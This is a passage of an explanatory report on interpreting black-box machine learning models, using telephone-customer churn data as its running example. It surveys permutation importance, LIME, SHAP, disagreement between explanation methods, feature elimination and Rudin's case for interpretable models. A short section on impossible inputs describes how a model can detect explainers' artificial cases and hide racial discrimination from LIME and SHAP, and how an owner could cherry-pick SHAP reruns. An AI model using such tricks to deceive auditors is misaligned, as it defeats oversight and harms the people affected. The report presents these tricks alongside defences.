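# Feature selection and model agreement as ways to interpret black-box machine learning models

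## Black-box predictors and the ways of learning about them

A black-box model is a predictive model that people cannot readily follow from inputs to output, because it is too complex or its owner keeps it secret. Lenders, hospitals and courts use such models to score loan applicants, patients and defendants, and researchers have proposed many ways to learn how the models produce these scores. In one, an analyst removes the model's inputs one at a time, retrains the model on the rest, and measures at each step how closely its predictions agree with those of another model, often a simpler one. *ALICE* (Anasashvili and Jeleskovic, 2024) implements this idea as a software library and tests it on a common business problem, predicting which customers of a telephone company will leave.

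### Predicting which customers leave

The data come from IBM's Telco Customer Churn dataset ("churn" means customers leaving). Anasashvili and Jeleskovic kept 7,032 of its 7,043 customer records after cleaning. They used 22 features, or measured inputs, for each customer, such as the number of months with the company, the monthly charge, the type of contract and the method of payment. Each record also has a label, the outcome to predict, which is whether the customer left during the quarter. Supervised learning fits a rule that predicts labels from features, using past cases that have both, and then applies the rule to new cases that have only features.

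A flexible model can overfit by memorizing the cases it learned from, so that it does very well on them but fails on new ones. To detect overfitting, analysts fit the model on one part of the data, the training set, and judge it on another part not used for fitting, the test set. The churn experiments put 80% of the records in the training set, which leaves about 1,400 customers for testing.

The plainest measure of success is accuracy, the share of cases that the model labels correctly. It misleads when one outcome is much rarer than the other. Suppose that a quarter of customers leave. A "model" that predicts that everyone stays is then 75% accurate, and useless to a company that wants to know whom to call. Two other measures concentrate on the customers who leave. Precision is the share of predicted leavers who really left; recall is the share of real leavers whom the model caught. The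 F1 score combines them in a harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (Wright, Burk and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a heart disease model tested on 90 patients, 40 of whom had the disease. The model flagged 38 patients, 35 of them correctly. Its precision was 35/38, or 92%, and its recall was 35/40, or 87.5%, which gives an F1 score of 0.90.

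Anasashvili and Jeleskovic compared three types of model on the churn data. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a fitted coefficient, adds the results, and converts the sum into a probability using an S-shaped curve. A random forest consists of many decision trees, each a branching series of tests, such as whether the customer joined less than a year ago. Each tree is trained on a random resample of the training data, with only a few randomly chosen features available at each branching, so that the trees differ. The forest's prediction is their majority vote. A neural network passes the features through successive layers. Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a non-linear function to it. Training gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

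Models like these usually produce a probability, which a threshold, commonly 0.5, converts into a label. This conversion can exaggerate differences between models. In an example from Wright and colleagues, one model gives a sick patient a probability of 0.49 and another gives 0.51, so the labels conflict even though the probabilities are nearly the same.

With all 22 features, logistic regression reached an F1 of 0.634 on the churn data, the neural network 0.620 and the random forest 0.612. These differences are too small to rank the models using a single test set of this size. The scores also don't measure whether the three models pick out the same customers or rely on the same features.

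### What makes a model a black box

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) distinguishes functions that are too complicated for any human to comprehend from functions that are proprietary. Rudin's main example of a proprietary black box is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again after release. According to *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), the documentation for COMPAS indicates that it is not too complicated to follow, so the obstacle to understanding it is lack of access.

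An analyst who has just trained a neural network can print every weight and still not understand how it makes predictions. Wright and colleagues count 11,301 parameters in a modest network with ten input features and two hidden layers of 100 units each. A logistic regression on the same ten features has eleven parameters, and each feature's coefficient gives the change in the log-odds of the outcome when that feature rises by one unit and the others stay fixed.

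A random forest is hard to interpret even though a single small decision tree is easy to use by hand. In the heart disease example, a doctor would start with the patient's thallium stress test. If the result is abnormal, the doctor checks how many major vessels show up under fluoroscopy, and the tree predicts disease if there is at least one. The forest in the churn experiments combines the votes of 100 trees of unlimited depth, which is too much for anyone to follow.

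Opacity comes in degrees. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) treats machine-learned models as no different from classical scientific ones "except in size". Rudin cites psychological research finding that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two. By that standard, even the churn logistic regression is hard to follow, because turning categories such as payment method into yes-or-no columns expands its 22 features to 32.

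### Four questions about a prediction

People who want to "understand" a churn model may want different things. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) helps sort these aims by defining what it would mean for a feature not to matter. Its definitions make three of the four questions below precise.

**What does this model do?** This question is about one fitted function, including its quirks. A feature is irrelevant to the function if changing it, with all others fixed, never changes the output. We may learn little about the customers themselves, because a model may rely heavily on a feature that has no real connection with whether they leave.

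**What does any good model need?** This question is about the information in the data. Let R* be the lowest average error that any model of a chosen class can reach with all the features, and let R*₋ⱼ be the lowest it can reach without feature j. The feature's relevance is the difference, R*₋ⱼ − R*. In the churn data, a customer's total charges are roughly the monthly charge times the number of months. One model may rely heavily on total charges, yet a model without them could be almost as accurate, because it can estimate them from the other two features. A feature can also be useless alone but highly relevant when combined with another. Raskutti and colleagues give the example of two fair coin tosses and an outcome that occurs exactly when the coins differ. Knowing one coin doesn't help predict the outcome, but knowing both determines it.

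A feature is causally irrelevant to an outcome if intervening to change its value would not change the distribution of outcomes. For example, customers who pay for technical support might leave less often only because settled customers are the ones who buy it. The feature would then help predict who leaves, but giving customers free support would not make them more likely to stay.

**Can this prediction be trusted?** A model that is accurate on average can still be wrong about one customer, and the probability it gives for her may be wrong too. Wright and colleagues advise caution with individual probabilities from a poorly calibrated model. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often outcomes occur, so that about 70% of the customers given a 70% chance of leaving do leave. Knowing which features the model used does not show whether its prediction is right, because it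 may have used them badly.

Raskutti and colleagues prove that some of the answers coincide under special conditions. If a company assigns free technical support by lottery and some technical conditions hold, support has no statistical association with leaving exactly when it has no effect on leaving. If the outcome follows from the features by a smooth enough rule without noise, and no feature is redundant, the features that the true rule ignores are exactly those that add no information to the rest. Ordinary customer records meet neither set of conditions, because customers chose their own contracts and services and several features overlap.

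Which question matters depends on who is asking. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) contrasts a rejected loan applicant with a cancer biologist. The applicant wants to know what to change to get the loan, so the bank's particular model is the thing to explain. The biologist has trained a model to find genes that determine the response to a drug, and does not care about that particular model, since many others might fit the data equally well. The biologist wants to know what good prediction needs and what causes the outcome, and a method suited to the applicant can serve those aims poorly. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) likewise argues that importance scores from different methods mean different things, and that they reveal something about the process behind the data only under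 certain conditions.

### Routes to an answer

Researchers use the terms "interpretability" and "explainability" inconsistently. In *GFGE*, Zhong (2026) finds three positions in the literature: that interpretability is a precondition of explainability, that explainable models are interpretable by default but interpretable models are not necessarily explainable, and that the terms are interchangeable. Seven of the 15 practitioners and academics interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) took the last view. Researchers who distinguish the terms do so in different ways. For Gambhir and colleagues, interpretability concerns a model's inner structure, and explainability concerns the model's connection to knowledge of the subject. In *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026), interpretability offers insight into the data,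 and explainability offers insight into the model.

In this report, as in Rudin's work, an "interpretable" model is one that a person can read directly, and an "explanation" is an account of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training.

The most direct approach is to build an **inherently interpretable model**. It is trained on the same labelled data as any other model, but its designer restricts its form, for example by capping the number of features or requiring that predicted risk never fall as some feature rises. Rudin holds that no single definition of interpretability can cover every field, because what people can read depends on the field. One of Rudin's examples is a list of three if-then rules that predicts re-arrest from age and the number of past crimes. People can see how such a model makes its predictions by reading it, but this doesn't show them how a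 black box that someone else is already using works.

**Post-hoc explanation** examines a black-box model after it has been trained, usually by running a set of cases through it. It may produce a score for each feature's contribution to a prediction (a feature attribution), a curve showing how predictions change as one feature varies, or a simple model fitted to imitate the black box's outputs (a surrogate model). LIME and SHAP are the best-known post-hoc methods. These methods, too, are used to learn what this particular model does.

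**Causal analysis** investigates what causes the outcome. It requires either an experiment or observational data, such as a table of customers, combined with assumptions about how the data arose. It produces an estimate of an effect or a graph with arrows from causes to effects. The graph is also relevant to prediction because it identifies the Markov boundary, the smallest set of features that makes all the others redundant for predicting the outcome.

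**Comparison of models** takes two or more models and a shared set of cases, and returns differences in performance, the degree to which the predictions agree, or both. The models may be of different types, or of one type trained with and without a given feature. If performance drops without a feature and no retraining restores it, any good model of that class needs the feature. If two models of similar accuracy make contradictory predictions about a customer, that is a reason to be cautious about the prediction. ALICE combines the two kinds of comparison, and Anasashvili and Jeleskovic also present a neural network's agreement with a logistic regression as insight into the network itself.

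The logistic regression in ALICE is trained on what the customers did, not on the network's output. This distinguishes it from a surrogate model, which is trained on the black box's predictions. When the logistic regression and the network agree, they have produced the same labels separately.

| Route | Takes in | Returns | Question addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherently interpretable model | Labelled data and a restriction on form | A predictor that people can read | What this model does |
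| Post-hoc explanation | A finished model and, usually, some cases | Attributions, curves or a surrogate model | What this model does |
| Causal analysis | An experiment, or data plus causal assumptions | An estimated effect or a causal graph | What causes the outcome |
| Comparison of models | Two or more models and shared cases | Differences in performance, degree of agreement | What any good model needs; whether to trust this prediction |

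### Scope and access

A local explanation covers one prediction, such as why the model predicts that a particular customer will leave. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over all customers, for instance by ranking the features by how much the predictions depend on them. The two can differ, since a feature that hardly matters on average may decide a particular case. Model comparison can also be global, as with an overall rate of agreement, or local, as with conflicting predictions for one customer.

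The other distinction is how much access to the model a method needs. Model-agnostic methods use only inputs and outputs, so they work on any type of model. For example, an analyst can raise one customer's monthly charge in the input, keep everything else fixed and see how the predicted probability changes, whether the model is a random forest or a neural network. Model-specific methods use the internals of one type of model, such as the splits in a forest's trees or the gradients of a network. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) treats scope, access and whether the explanation is built in or comes after training as three independent distinctions, although most methods in computational pathology are post hoc, model-specific and local.

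Comparing predictions is model-agnostic in this sense, but removing features requires retraining the model, which cannot be done with only its inputs and outputs. Feature removal is therefore available to the telephone company, which can retrain its own churn model, but not to a defendant with a COMPAS score.

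## Explaining a finished model after training

A telephone company can study a churn model it already has without retraining it. Permutation importance measures how much the whole model depends on each feature, LIME and SHAP explain one prediction at a time, and a global surrogate is a simpler model trained to imitate the original. These methods often produce conflicting explanations of the same model.

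### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much worse a model predicts when one feature stops carrying information. The analyst first computes the model's average error, or loss, on a set of customers. She then shuffles one column of the table, such as contract type, so that each customer receives another customer's value. The column keeps the same mix of values but is no longer related to the rest of the record. She runs the altered table through the same model and computes the loss again.

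Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, call the ratio of the two losses model reliance:

model reliance = loss with the feature scrambled / loss on the original data

If a churn model mislabels 20% of customers normally and 30% when contract type is scrambled, its reliance on contract type is 1.5. A value of 1 means scrambling makes no difference, and a value of 2 means it doubles the loss. The value falls below 1 when scrambling a feature improves the model's predictions, as happens if the model treats the feature as a sign of leaving when it is a sign of staying.

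The idea comes from Leo Breiman's 2001 work on random forests, which used a single random shuffle. Fisher and colleagues instead pair each customer's value for the feature with every other customer's remaining features and average the results, so the result does not depend on how one shuffle turns out. For large datasets, they offer a faster version that splits the customers in half and swaps the feature's values between the halves.

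Model reliance measures how much one fitted model depends on a feature. Retraining without the feature measures what Fisher and colleagues call algorithm reliance. The two can differ because the retrained model can use other features to make up for the missing one.

### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model to the black box's behaviour near that case. A function that is too complicated to summarize as a whole may still be close to a straight line in a small region. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, use this in five steps:

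1. Describe the case in yes-or-no terms that a person can understand, such as which words a text contains or which patches of an image are visible.
2. Create thousands of variants of the case by switching some of these components off at random.
3. Run each variant through the black box and record the output.
4. Give each variant a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original case.
5. Fit a linear model with only a few terms to the weighted outputs. Its coefficients are the explanation.

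Formally, LIME chooses the simple model g that minimizes

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the black box, πₓ is the weight for closeness to the case x, L is the weighted squared difference between the outputs of f and g, and Ω penalizes complexity. Explaining one prediction of a 1,000-tree forest using 5,000 variants took under three seconds on a laptop.

To test whether the explanations were faithful, Ribeiro and colleagues used models whose workings they already knew. These were logistic regressions and decision trees trained to use at most ten features for any one product review. LIME recovered more than 90% of those features on average. This is weaker evidence about neural networks, where nobody has a known list of features to check the explanations against.

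"Why Should I Trust You?" also tested whether explanations help people notice a bad model. The researchers deliberately trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so that it learned to detect snow. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including one husky in snow that it had labeled a wolf. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the students saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snowy background, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The experiment had no comparison group that looked at the photographs again without explanations, and reliance on snow is an easy flaw to recognize.

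A second experiment involved a more realistic flaw. A classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism was 94% accurate on its test set, but LIME showed that it relied on words from message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". Its accuracy on newly collected web pages was 57.3%. A version trained on cleaned-up text reached 69.0% on those pages, although it scored 88.6% on the original test set. Most crowd workers who compared explanations of the two versions picked the one that was more accurate on the web pages, whereas anyone choosing by test accuracy alone would have picked the other.

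LIME's output depends on the random variants and on the analyst's choice of how quickly the weights shrink. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows sources of uncertainty in the fitting process that users should not overlook. If the black box curves sharply even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the linear model fits and reporting the result to the user.

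### Shapley values and SHAP

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) assigns each feature a share of the difference between one prediction and the model's average prediction. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) adapted it from a game theory rule for sharing a team's winnings among its players. SHAP treats each feature as a player, and the feature's share is the average amount it adds to the prediction across every possible order of adding the features.

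Let v(S) be the model's expected output given only the features in the set S, and let d be the number of features. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out feature i. The second bracket is the change in the output when feature i joins S. The first is the fraction of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

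Suppose that a churn model has two features, contract type and monthly charge, and that its average predicted probability of leaving is 0.25. For one customer it predicts 0.60. Given only her contract type, its expected output is 0.40; given only her monthly charge, it is 0.30. There are two possible orders:

| Order | Contract type adds | Monthly charge adds |
|---|---|---|
| Contract type first | 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15 | 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 |
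| Monthly charge first | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 | 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.225 | 0.125 |

The two Shapley values add up to 0.35, which is the gap between this customer's 0.60 and the average of 0.25.

Lundberg and Lee show that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of feature contributions, only Shapley values combine three properties: local accuracy (the contributions add up to the prediction), missingness (a missing feature contributes nothing), and consistency (a feature's contribution does not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before, whatever the other features are). LIME's usual settings violate local accuracy or consistency. Kernel SHAP, a widely used version of SHAP, runs a LIME-style regression with weights chosen so that its coefficients are the Shapley values.

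Most models cannot make a prediction with blanks in the input, so computing v(S) requires values for the features outside S. SHAP software takes these values from other customers, called the background data, and averages the resulting outputs. Under Lundberg and Lee's definition, those customers should resemble this one on the features in S, but a common shortcut treats the features as independent and uses values from any customer. An exact calculation also needs every possible set S. With 22 churn features, there are more than two million sets per feature, so the software usually works with a sample of them.

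### Global surrogates and fidelity

An analyst can train a global surrogate, such as a small decision tree, on the black box's predictions for many customers and then read it as an approximate description of the black box. The usual measure of success is fidelity, which for labels is the share of customers who get the same label from both models.

Fidelity therefore measures agreement between two models. LIME also compares two models, but only around one case, where L in its formula measures the disagreement between a linear model and the black box. Lundberg and Lee describe any explanation of a prediction as a model itself.

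Fidelity measures how often a surrogate model's predictions match the black box's, so it has the weaknesses of agreement measures in general. If a black box predicts that 80% of customers will stay, a surrogate that predicts that everyone stays has a fidelity of 80% but explains nothing. Two models can also assign the same labels using different features. A surrogate might use total charges where the black box uses the monthly charge and the number of months, and their labels would rarely differ for ordinary customers.

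Fidelity can be modest even for flexible models. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) trained four models to predict from seven features whether COMPAS rates a defendant as high or low risk. The models were between 73% and 79% accurate on test cases. The paper did not present them as surrogates, but this accuracy is in effect their fidelity to COMPAS. Even the best model disagreed with COMPAS on about one defendant in five, so using it to explain COMPAS would mean explaining the wrong rating in those cases.

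### When explanation methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used methods such as LIME and SHAP at work, at three American technology and finance companies. Of the 25, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen explanations conflict. One recalled a loan denial in which bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

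Most interviewees judged whether explanations conflicted by comparing which features ranked highest (21 of 25), whether each feature pushed the prediction up or down (19), and the order of the top features (18). Sixteen also checked the relative order of particular features, such as salary and credit score. Almost nobody compared the raw scores, because different methods put them on different scales.

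Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six metrics. Suppose that one explanation of a churn prediction ranks contract type (+), months with the company (−), monthly charge (+) and technical support (−), in that order, where the signs show whether a feature raises or lowers the predicted risk. A second explanation ranks contract type (+), months (+), technical support (−) and monthly charge (+). The metrics score this pair very differently:

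| Metric | What it measures | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k features that appear in both lists | 4/4 = 1.00 |
| Rank agreement | Share that appear in both lists at the same rank | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both lists with the same sign | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with both the same rank and the same sign | 1/4 = 0.25 |
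| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation of the ranks of chosen features | 0.80 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs of chosen features in the same order | 5/6 = 0.83 |

They then compared six explanation methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP and four that use gradients, the rates at which the model's output changes as each feature changes slightly. The plain gradient method reports these rates unchanged. SmoothGrad averages them over noisy copies of the case, "gradient times input" multiplies each by the feature's value, and integrated gradients averages them along a path from a reference input to the case.

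For tabular data, the researchers used COMPAS records and a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS records, feature agreement was fairly high, but scores on the stricter metrics were lower. High feature agreement means little here, because the metric compared the top five of only seven features, and any two such lists must share at least three. Of the 15 pairs of methods, 14 produced negative rank correlations for several defendants, meaning that the two methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. Some pairs regularly agreed, such as plain gradients and SmoothGrad. Disagreement was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression.

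Disagreement was worse on text, where the model sorted news sentences by topic and each word was a feature. Among the top 11 words, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods.

For images, agreement between explanation methods depended on what counted as a feature. With segments of the image as features, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a feature agreement of 0.95 and a rank correlation of 0.90. With single pixels as features, the rank correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001.

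In a final study, 25 participants, 12 of whom had also taken part in the interviews, each looked at five pairs of explanations for predictions from the COMPAS neural network. Participants said 68% of the pairs mostly or completely disagreed, which is expected because the researchers had picked pairs that conflicted strongly. When choosing between the two explanations, participants answered "it depends" in 38% of cases. They chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the conflicts in which it appeared, and gradient times input in 7.0%. A third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, another third concerned how well the explanation fit the participant's own intuition, and 23% concerned the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

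Fourteen participants had met such conflicts in their own work. Seven settled them with personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to settle them, and only two proposed a measure such as fidelity. The sample is small, but the participants were recruited through groups interested in explanation methods, so there is little reason to expect less specialized users to do better.

Two methods can disagree and both be correct. Krishna and colleagues point to later work by Tessa Han and others, which found that all these methods fit a linear approximation to the model, but over different neighbourhoods and with different measures of error. Because both methods produce a ranked list of features, a user can easily mistake the lists for rival answers to the same question.

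### Explanations that change on a rerun

The same method can also give different explanations for the same prediction. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) kept the model, the input and the prediction fixed and ran SHAP five times, each time with a fresh sample of 100 background cases, a size common in SHAP tutorials. In one example, a neural network gives a German loan applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk. The top three features are the amount of credit, existing credits and the length of the loan in one run, but savings, checking account status and credit history in another.

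That applicant is an extreme case. No feature appeared in her top three in four or more of the five runs, while the median applicant in the same data had three features that did. Across all test cases, the top feature changed at least once in five runs for 8.1% of the German applicants and 11.4% of patients in a diabetes dataset. In a larger credit dataset, Give Me Some Credit, it changed for 67.7% of borrowers. The top feature also changed for some predictions that the model made with high confidence.

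The scores themselves changed little between runs. Hwang and colleagues suggest that many features have nearly equal scores, so a small shift reorders them. Part of the problem is therefore that near-ties are presented as a ranking, and giving each feature's range of scores over several runs would be less misleading.

More computation also helps. With 1,600 background cases instead of 100, the share of run pairs with different top-three sets in the larger credit dataset fell from 49% to 19%. However, even with only 100 background cases, a single run over that dataset's 9,000 test borrowers took about 24 hours on one graphics processor. Summarizing the background data with a few representative cases, using K-means clustering, takes less computation. This made the explanations much more stable, but it could also move them away from the result based on all the training data. For a decision tree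 on the same borrowers, 89% of the K-means explanations had top-three features that differed from that result by more than the study's threshold, compared with 6% under random sampling. The explanations can shift this way because summarizing the background slightly changes what SHAP calculates.

### Impossible inputs and deliberate deception

Permutation importance, LIME and SHAP all run artificial cases through the model, and many of these cases could not exist. If an analyst shuffles total charges separately from the other columns, some customers who joined last month will appear to have paid thousands of dollars. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) gives the examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. The model never learned from such cases, so its outputs for them are arbitrary, but they still affect the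 importance score.

One response is to restrict the shuffling so that the new values remain plausible given the rest of the record. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* proposes three ways to do this and reports that they identify the truly important variables far better than unrestricted shuffling. The analyst must also estimate how the features depend on one another, so variable importance "requires at least one more model", as the subtitle of *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) puts it.

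Restricted shuffling also changes the meaning of the score, which now measures how much the model relies on information found in that feature but not in the others. Total charges, which overlap almost completely with two other features, would score close to zero even if the model uses them heavily. A company that wants to know what its model computes may prefer the unrestricted score, even though unrestricted shuffling creates customers who could not exist.

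The artificial cases that explanation methods generate also make deception possible. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that detect whether a case is real or artificial and discriminate only on the real ones. A risk model built this way could base its decisions about real defendants on race, while LIME and SHAP, which learn mostly from the artificial cases, attribute those decisions to a harmless feature.

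*SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against this attack. An auditor can also compare the model's decisions for real people of different races, which the detector does not disguise. The danger is greatest when the model's owner also controls the explanation. The rerun results suggest an even easier trick, in which the owner runs SHAP several times and shows the applicant the most convenient explanation. A company that explains its churn model for its own use has no motive to use either trick.

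### What attributions cannot reveal

A customer with a high attribution for her monthly charge might expect a lower charge to reduce her predicted risk of leaving. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this inference can be no better than random guessing. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the model's average prediction over some baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

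Suppose a model with one feature, the monthly charge, gives a customer who pays $70 a 0.60 probability of leaving, and the average prediction is 0.25. Completeness fixes the attribution at the difference, 0.35. One model with these numbers might predict 0.65 at a charge of $75, and another might predict 0.55. Both have the same attribution, so the attribution doesn't show whether the predicted risk rises or falls with the charge. Bilodeau and colleagues extend this result to many features, for any class of models flexible enough to contain such pairs, including neural networks of reasonable size. Even if a feature's attribution is zero, changing the feature may change the prediction. They cite a study of clinical trials in which Shapley values near zero were taken to show that some eligibility rules had no effect on the survival result.

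The theorem covers only the worst case, so attributions could still work well for typical models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied average performance, and found failures both in theory, for a family of polynomial models, and in experiments on eight datasets. However, attributions identify the behaviour of linear models, and plain gradients are reliable for very small changes.

They propose testing the model directly instead. To learn whether a lower charge would reduce the predicted risk, an analyst can lower the charge in the input and run the model again, as many times as necessary. The analyst needs a specific question to do this, whereas people can read a ranked list of features without one. SHAP divides the 0.35 correctly among the features, but it is a mistake to read that division as a forecast of what would happen if a feature changed.

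*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports that, for very simple functions, a single group of correlated features is enough to make accurate feature-by-feature attribution impossible, but scores for whole groups of features can be accurate. For the churn data, this would mean one joint score for months, monthly charge and total charges.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin concludes that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use inherently interpretable models instead. Rudin argues that an explanation that matched the black box in every case could replace it, while any other explanation is wrong about some people, and someone who reads only the explanation cannot tell which ones. Ribeiro and colleagues agree that an explanation can seldom be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model, but they think that faithfulness near one case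 is enough to be useful. Rudin fears that such explanations will prolong bad practice and could do catastrophic harm.

Rudin proposes that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) predicts that this rule would nearly end the use of black boxes in such decisions, based on the belief that a similarly accurate interpretable model almost always exists.

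*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) mentions critics of this belief, who object that the loss of accuracy may be prohibitive, especially compared with very large models trained on broad data. For tabular data, the evidence is mixed. Logistic regression did as well as the more complex models on the churn data, but neural networks beat it on all three datasets in Schwarzschild and colleagues' experiments, which covered bank marketing, house prices and electricity prices.

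Another reply is that explanations are sometimes the only option. A defendant with a COMPAS score cannot replace COMPAS with a more readable model. Rudin answers that the court should not be using COMPAS, but that does not give this defendant an explanation. The case for interpretable models is strongest for an organization that is still choosing a model. The telephone company can compare a simple model with a complex one before committing to either.

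### Does consensus make an explanation truer?

Some researchers try to resolve conflicts between explanations by combining them. In *Fighting the disagreement in Explainable Machine Learning with consensus*, Banegas-Luna, Martínez-Cortés and Pérez-Sánchez (2023) created four artificial datasets whose outcomes followed known rules involving three or four features, and added up to 72 irrelevant features. They trained five types of model on each dataset, explained the models with several methods and combined the results in six ways. The plain average of the scores found the right features almost every time. The average of the ranks found them in only 2 of 20 tests, and the harmonic mean never did. Their own formula, which gives more weight to accurate models and confident predictions, produced the best results.

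Whether the consensus is right therefore depends on the choice of formula, and on real data nobody knows the right features in advance. The test was also easier in one respect, because its features were separate random numbers, without the overlaps that cause trouble in customer records. Banegas-Luna and colleagues judged the explanations against the rule that generated the data, so it made sense to give inaccurate models less weight. But that weighting is wrong for someone who wants to know what an inaccurate model does, since a faithful explanation should show the model's mistakes.

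Schwarzschild and colleagues change the model instead of the explanations. They train a neural network for both accuracy and agreement between two explanation methods, plain gradients and integrated gradients. On the house price data, the share of feature pairs that these two methods ranked in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. It also rose for methods not used in training, from 56% to 79% for SmoothGrad and LIME. On the electricity data, increasing agreement lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

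The explanations might have come to agree by becoming equally uninformative. To check this, Schwarzschild and colleagues added random features that could not help prediction and counted how often one appeared among the top five. For LIME on the electricity data, this rate fell from 11.8% to 9.1%, so the explanations had not degraded in this respect. But the models had changed to behave more like linear ones. The methods now agreed about a different model, perhaps one that is easier to explain, and their agreement does not help anyone who needs an explanation of the original. The researchers themselves write that better consensus does not inherently make a model more interpretable.

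Agreement between methods is weak evidence that an explanation is correct when the methods share flaws. The attack by Slack and colleagues can make both LIME and SHAP give misleading explanations, because both depend on artificial cases. SHAP and integrated gradients could agree perfectly and still fail to show whether a prediction would rise or fall, because the impossibility theorem covers both. Tests with a known answer, such as Ribeiro and colleagues' ten-feature models and the random features in the electricity data, give better evidence because an explanation can fail them even when every method agrees with it.

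## Selecting features by retraining without them

Permutation importance, LIME and SHAP leave the model as it is and change its inputs. An analyst who can retrain the model can instead delete a feature from the data, fit the model again and see how much worse it predicts. Several feature selection methods work this way. They are usually used to produce a smaller model that takes less computation to run and is easier to read, but the results also provide information about the features.

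### Filters, wrappers and embedded methods

Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown describe three conventional families of selection methods in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms* (2018). A **filter** scores features using statistics of the data, without reference to any particular model. The F-test, for example, compares the difference in a feature's average between customers who left and customers who stayed with the feature's variation within each group. Filters are fast, but one that scores each feature separately cannot detect that total charges mostly repeat information in other features.

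A **wrapper** trains a model on a candidate set of features, measures its error and uses the result to decide which set to try next. An **embedded** method chooses features while it fits the model. The best-known example is the lasso, a linear or logistic regression that minimizes

prediction loss + λ × (sum of the absolute values of the coefficients)

The penalty pushes some coefficients to exactly zero, which removes those features from the model. A larger λ leaves fewer of them.

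Different methods can select very different numbers of features from the same data. *Outcome prediction based on microarray analysis* describes two attempts to distinguish two types of leukaemia by the activity of patients' genes. One team selected 50 genes with a filter, while another selected eight from the same dataset with a wrapper.

### Backward elimination

Backward elimination is a wrapper that starts with every feature and removes them one at a time:

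1. Train the model on all the features and record its performance on held-out cases.
2. For each remaining feature, train a new model without it and record the performance.
3. Permanently remove the feature whose absence hurt performance least, or improved it most.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until one feature remains.
5. Choose a set from the sequence, such as the smallest one that performs nearly as well as the best.

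Backward elimination on the 22 churn features takes one fit for the first step, 22 for the first round of removals, 21 for the next, and so on down to two for the last. That is 253 fits in total, or n(n + 1)/2 for n features. Trying every subset would take 2²², or about 4.2 million. Scoring each subset by five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests on each in turn, would raise the 253 fits to 1,265.

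Forward selection starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one that improves the model most. Running it to the end takes 253 fits, the same as backward elimination, but an analyst who wants only five features can stop after 100 fits, whereas backward elimination needs 239 to reach five.

Recursive feature elimination needs even less computation, because it fits only one model per round and drops the feature with the least weight in that model. For 22 features, this takes 22 fits. *MarkerScout* (2026) uses it to look for signs of disease, with a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups by the widest possible margin. The features must be on a common scale, because the size of a weight depends on its feature's units. Recursive elimination relies on the assumption that removing a feature with a small weight causes only a small loss in performance, and it doesn't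 test this before dropping the feature.

### What removal measures

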